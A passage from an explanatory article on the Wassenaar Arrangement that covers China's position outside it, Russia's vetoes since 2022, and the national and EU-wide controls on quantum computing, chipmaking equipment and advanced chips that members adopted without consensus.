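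It seems more likely that China never formally applied. The Vienna diplomat was speaking specifically about Wassenaar, and the Saferworld finding supports the same conclusion. SIPRI covers the three regimes in a single sentence and may have generalised from the missile regime. However, the diplomat is anonymous, and SIPRI's account is hard to dismiss because it was written by specialists in export controls.

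### The arguments over Chinese membership

Members disagreed about China from the start. At a US Senate hearing in April 2000, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said some members did not see China as a target and wanted it to join. The members with the most advanced industrial economies regarded it as "an important market, not a threat", and had told Washington they would serve that market. Reinsch thought China first had to come closer to international norms on proliferation and arms sales, and said there was "no question that they are not there yet".

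Any Chinese application today would need consensus, as Montenegro's did. The Vienna source expected "different views" among members such as Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan. The United States and Japan might well object that admission would give China a political victory. India would also have a vote, and China has obstructed one of India's own applications.

In 2022 China's foreign ministry said that the Arrangement and the other regimes had not fully resolved their "inadequacy in inclusiveness and transparency". It accused certain countries of trying to turn them into "a new COCOM", and cited the founders' promise not to target any state. The comparison is only partly fair, because Wassenaar members, unlike CoCom's, cannot veto one another's sales to China. The ministry's complaint about targeting is stronger when applied to the controls on chip technology that the United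 States has aimed at China since 2018, but many of these go beyond the Wassenaar lists.

China has also taken its case to the United Nations, proposing four resolutions since 2021 on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The most recent one calls on states to protect developing countries' right to use technology peacefully, and to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). A General Assembly committee approved it at the end of October 2026, and the full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that the large majority showed how unpopular it was to abuse export controls and build a technological "iron curtain". Such General Assembly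 resolutions do not bind states, so Wassenaar members can continue to refuse licences.

China's own conduct weakens its complaint. Since 2023 it has extended its export controls to critical minerals and the technology for processing them. According to SIPRI, it has used controls to retaliate against American restrictions and tariffs, and to punish Japan for its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. One day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese firms accused of supplying Russia's arms industry, China restricted exports to certain European companies, citing their arms sales to Taiwan. Some governments say that Beijing has not properly explained the security reasons for its new controls.

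SIPRI treats this as a reason to bring China closer to the regimes. It suggests that members of the three regimes review China's applications, because even small steps towards admission might encourage Beijing to drop controls that go beyond the common lists. Over time, China might align its controls with those lists and apply them for the same purposes as the regimes. SIPRI calls the idea "highly challenging" at present and accepts that China may not give up a tool it has found useful.

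The Arrangement's rules create another drawback to the proposal. If China joined, members would no longer have to report to one another when they refused to sell sensitive goods to Chinese buyers, and China could block new entries on the lists. Members would give up a lot in return for a change in Chinese policy that they could not enforce under the Initial Elements. A review that stopped short of admission would avoid these problems, but it would also give Beijing less reason to respond.

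Keeping China out may also increasingly weaken the case for controls that members would otherwise want. Members consider whether outsiders can supply an item when deciding whether to control it, and China now produces many advanced goods, including semiconductors and components for quantum computers.

### Following the lists from outside

A government can adopt the Wassenaar lists without joining, because the Arrangement publishes them online. Members encourage this. The Vienna source said members want strong controls in non-member countries, including China, to create a "level playing field".

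The Arrangement began serious outreach in the early 2000s. Its first seminar for outsiders, in October 2004, drew more than 130 specialists from over 35 countries to Vienna. It also offers some non-members a technical briefing on changes to the lists. The 2023 briefing was the first since 2018, so for several years officials from non-member countries had to work out the changes from the published texts or ask a member government.

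Singapore and Taiwan, both important centres of the electronics trade, draw on published control lists. Singapore lists the goods that need a permit in an order under its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, with military and dual-use items listed separately. The military list draws on the Wassenaar Munitions List, and the dual-use list uses the same numbering as the EU's. Taiwan regulates what it calls strategic high-tech commodities under its Foreign Trade Act and bases its dual-use list on the EU's. A change to the Wassenaar lists can therefore reach Taiwanese law through the EU list, but only after both the EU and Taiwan have updated their rules.

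Taiwan could hardly join, because the Arrangement admits states and its members do not recognise Taiwan as one. Following the lists still helps Singapore and Taiwan, because a foreign government is more likely to license sensitive equipment for a buyer there if local law restricts its resale.

Other outsiders follow the lists more selectively. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, counts Israel, China and Belarus as the major arms exporters outside the Arrangement. Indian Defence Review says that Israel and China have both aligned their controls with the Wassenaar lists, though China has done so only in part. Its foreign ministry says it has drawn on the Arrangement's lists and best practices, and its justice ministry said in 2024 that some of its dual-use entries, including drones, came from the Wassenaar list. But its controls on critical minerals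 go well beyond anything members have agreed.

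## Russia's vetoes since 2022 and the controls adopted without consensus

Governments that copy the Wassenaar lists, whether or not they are members, get only the entries that all 42 members have accepted. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the lists have lacked some of the technologies that Western governments most want to control. SIPRI reports that members have failed to adopt several major proposals in that time, and that Russia has vetoed new entries in the Arrangement and in the two other regimes it belongs to, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

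The disputed proposals mainly cover quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing chips, and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Members still agreed on modest changes to the control lists in 2024 and 2025, so Russia seems to block proposals selectively.

### How outsiders know, and what Russia wants

Members negotiate in confidence, and the chair's yearly statements do not list failed proposals or the states that opposed them, but some member governments have publicly blamed Russia. In its memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission explains that the regimes made few changes in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia". The Commission is not a member of the Arrangement, but 26 of the 27 EU countries are.

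The EU's control list also shows which technologies EU governments wanted to control and the Arrangement had not listed. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that entries numbered in a "500 series", such as 3A501, cover items that the regimes have not agreed on. The numbers do not show who objected, and since a proposal can stay under negotiation for three years, some of these items may only have been awaiting a decision. The evidence that Russia is obstructing the Arrangement is strong, but it is weaker for any single entry.

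Russia's reasons are known mostly from secondhand accounts. CSIS writes that Russia values its membership for the international status it brings, and that Russia also wants to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it" and to veto proposals that could "harm its economic or security interests". CSIS does not identify whose words these are.

The first quoted aim echoes the founders' promise not to target any state, but it is a poor argument against listing quantum computers, because list entries name no countries and would apply to exports to any country. The second is easier to understand. Western sanctions already deny Russia many of these goods, so a new common entry would make the most difference in member states that have not joined the sanctions. Turkey is one, and the European Parliament's researchers name it among the places through which Western components still reach Russia.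 A veto spares Turkish exporters a licence requirement that might close off part of that trade. This is a guess at Russia's motives, but it would explain why Russia tolerates new wording on parachutes and objects to controls on chips.

### Why the other members cannot expel Russia

The Initial Elements contain no expulsion procedure, and the other members could create one only with Russia's consent. CSIS expects Russia neither to vote for its own removal nor to leave. CSIS found few precedents in other organisations. In one, the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

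An attempt to expel Russia might also drive other members away, leaving what CSIS calls a "minus several" framework. The membership of the main coalition restricting exports to Russia suggests how many could leave. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) names the coalition's 39 members, which have imposed substantially similar export controls in response to the invasion. Of these, 35 belong to the Arrangement. The seven Wassenaar members outside the coalition are Russia, Ukraine, Argentina, India, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey. Ukraine is unlikely to object to Russia's removal, but the other five have stayed out of the coalition and might not remain in a Wassenaar without Russia.

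### National controls and the American exemption

American and EU officials began seriously discussing a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024, at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council. The phrase covered both excluding Russia from the Arrangement and coordinating controls without it. They reached no conclusion, but Spain, the Netherlands and Japan had already taken the second course by adding national controls in 2023, and many more governments did so in 2024. The dates below come from CSIS.

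| Date in 2024 | Government | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, advanced transistors, additive manufacturing |
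| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |

Several governments presented these steps as ways to repair the common system. Japan wanted to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Norway announced its own controls in October and stressed that they would work only if as many countries as possible adopted the same ones.

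The American rule gave other governments a reason to adopt matching controls. It generally requires a licence to export any of 24 technologies, but exempts exports to countries that have an equivalent control on the technology being sold. Eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) had adopted or announced similar controls and qualified for the exemption for at least some of the technologies. Russia has no vote on these controls, but the US government decides which countries' controls count as equivalent, so its partners have less say than they would in a body that works by consensus.

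Japan's trade ministry also considered relying less on lists. Its interim report of April 2024 proposed stronger "catch-all" controls for conventional weapons. These controls require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter has reason to suspect a dangerous use. No Wassenaar member can veto them, but they leave exporters to judge their customers, so the ministry also wanted clearer warning signs for risky sales.

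### How the EU listed items that the Arrangement had not

National controls work badly inside the EU because goods move freely between its members. A company can buy an item in a country that restricts its export, take it to one that does not, and ship it abroad from there. The Commission calls this "forum shopping". However, it believes it has no authority to impose uniform controls independently of the regimes, except on cybersurveillance items, because the member states, rather than the EU, belong to bodies such as the Arrangement. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports both points in its summary of a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

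In a January 2024 White Paper, the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU list when the regimes were slow to decide. According to CSIS, EU governments discussed a new legal framework for this, but the Commission eventually used a power it already had. Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation lets it amend the list in line with commitments that EU countries "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes". The article does not expressly require the regime as a whole to have adopted those commitments.

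On 23 May 2025 the EU countries told the Commission that they had all committed, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission added those items to its list on 8 September and acknowledged that the Arrangement had not yet added them to its own. Neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped the update, and it took effect on 15 November 2025. The new entries included quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing chips and additive manufacturing machines. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that Britain, which already had some of these controls, scheduled similar 500-series entries for 16 December.

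The legal argument is open to challenge because the 26 governments may not be acting "as members" of the Arrangement when they promise one another to control an item that the 42-member body has declined to list. Cyprus, the one EU country outside the Arrangement, cannot have accepted anything as a member, though the word "also" may have been included to cover Cyprus. The method probably also requires all 27 EU governments to agree, so a single one could hold up an entry much as Russia does in Vienna.

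The Commission has used the same route again for its 2026 update, in force since 20 November. The update combines decisions that the regimes took in 2025 with what The Brussels Times describes as additional commitments by EU countries within the Arrangement. AEB's numbers for the new entries help distinguish the two. Entry 3B501 now covers equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography, for EUV masks (the patterned plates from which a scanner prints a chip) and for cleaning wafers one at a time. EUV scanners were already on the common list, so the lithography item presumably covers other equipment used in the process. Entry 3A501 now covers additional advanced computing chips, including some with one or more digital processing units, as well as power switches and a type of rotation sensor.

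The Commission evidently means to continue. Its power to amend the list ran for five years from September 2021, and it asked for five more in its *Delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026). According to that document, the normal grounds for using the power include commitments that EU countries make as Wassenaar members, as well as decisions of the regimes themselves.

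EU-wide entries have not replaced national ones, and more than half of EU countries had extra controls of their own in 2025. In July 2026 the Commission published a new compilation of national lists (Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026)). EU law lets one country require a licence for items on another's list, which helps prevent forum shopping, but only where governments choose to use this power. The Commission also opened a consultation that month on whether the whole dual-use regulation was still fit for purpose (MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026)).

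### The reduced American role

SIPRI describes the United States as "until recently" a leading member of all four regimes. Under President Biden, the United States often imposed controls on China that went further than the common lists, but it still supported the regimes' work. In March 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". SIPRI repeated this report in June 2026 and mentioned no reversal. It adds that the administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, which makes it harder to persuade other governments that a proposed control is about security.

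The travel limits affect one of the Experts Group's largest delegations, but members still agreed on list changes in December 2025. It is hard to separate the limits' effect on more ambitious proposals from Russia's effect.

The United States remains interested in its allies' exports and has long been willing to act alone. In October 2023 it extended its controls to two older generations of ASML's lithography machines, after the Dutch had cooperated on the newest ones. In 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would seek to have partner countries apply American restrictions to their own exports of chipmaking equipment. SIPRI reports that some American observers think this would probably fail unless the US government resumes negotiations with those partners. At the end of November, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, responded to a US bill that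 could hurt ASML, apparently the MATCH Act, by insisting that the EU's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage" (Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026)).

### Working around Russia

Acting without Russia appeals to governments that want new controls soon because they need nobody's permission. They can also borrow wording that their experts have already discussed in Vienna. VDMA, an association of more than 3,600 engineering companies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, urged member governments to put the discussed proposals into effect whatever Russia did. By November 2025 the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and the whole EU had controls on quantum computing and on semiconductor technology.

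Adopting controls without consensus was not especially quick. France introduced its controls in February 2024, but the EU-wide controls came 21 months later, about as long as a new entry takes to reach EU law through the Arrangement when nobody objects. In the meantime, companies faced different rules in different countries, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU noted that smaller firms struggled with the conflicts.

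Controls adopted without consensus also lead to less reporting, because members must notify one another of denials and undercuts only for items on the common lists. If Japan refuses to license a quantum computer under a purely national control, the Initial Elements do not require it to tell Canada, and Canada could license the same sale without notifying anyone. EU countries share their refusals with one another, and Britain can see them in connection with exports from Northern Ireland. Other governments can exchange the information privately, but each has to arrange the exchange itself.

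### A new regime of leading suppliers

A smaller group that excluded Russia from its discussions could restore that exchange of information and make decisions faster. CSIS reports that some experts favour "mini-regimes" modelled on the G7, with other important technology suppliers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. The case is strongest for chipmaking equipment, because so few countries make the most advanced machines that their governments could control the supply. Two Swedish industry associations have called for the EU to set up its own regime, separate from Wassenaar.

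CSIS warns that dissolving the Arrangement could undermine national laws that rely on its lists. This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because governments could keep the lists in national law until a new regime was in place, as CoCom's members did. Agreeing on that regime's purpose would be harder. A group set up to control advanced chips would mostly restrict China, and European governments are wary of joining any group that does so explicitly. They have a lot to lose, since China received 25% of the value of the individual and general export authorisations that EU countries reported for 2024, more than any other destination.

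CoCom's members also took more than two and a half years to adopt the Initial Elements after deciding to replace CoCom, even with strong backing from the US State Department. A new regime would need similar American support, but Washington has cut its officials' contacts with foreign governments. SIPRI observes that proposals for alternatives have gained little support.

### Keeping the Arrangement as a forum and a shared list

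SIPRI makes the best case for keeping the Arrangement, which is that its discussions are still useful despite Russia's veto. Members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing in Vienna, failed to adopt them there, and then introduced them nationally. SIPRI's summary of its 2026 yearbook chapter, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, says the deadlock led a growing number of states, and the EU, to adopt controls that members had proposed and discussed in the Arrangement. It also found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing instruments.

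The order of events alone does not prove that the Vienna talks were needed. Washington was also dealing directly with the Dutch over chipmaking equipment, and with the EU through the Trade and Technology Council, so some of the controls might have been adopted without the talks. The EU's legal argument is better evidence that the talks mattered. The Commission could add the blocked items only because EU countries had accepted commitments as Wassenaar members. Without the Arrangement, it would have needed another regime or a new law.

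While Russia remains a member, its experts can learn which technologies the other members consider most important and where the proposed thresholds lie. The shared list also becomes less useful to the governments that copy it if it omits new technologies. The EU's list may partly replace it, and its 500-series entries could spread to Taiwan and perhaps Singapore without a Plenary's approval.

According to the chair's 2025 statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the next Plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, when members were also to mark the Arrangement's 30th anniversary.
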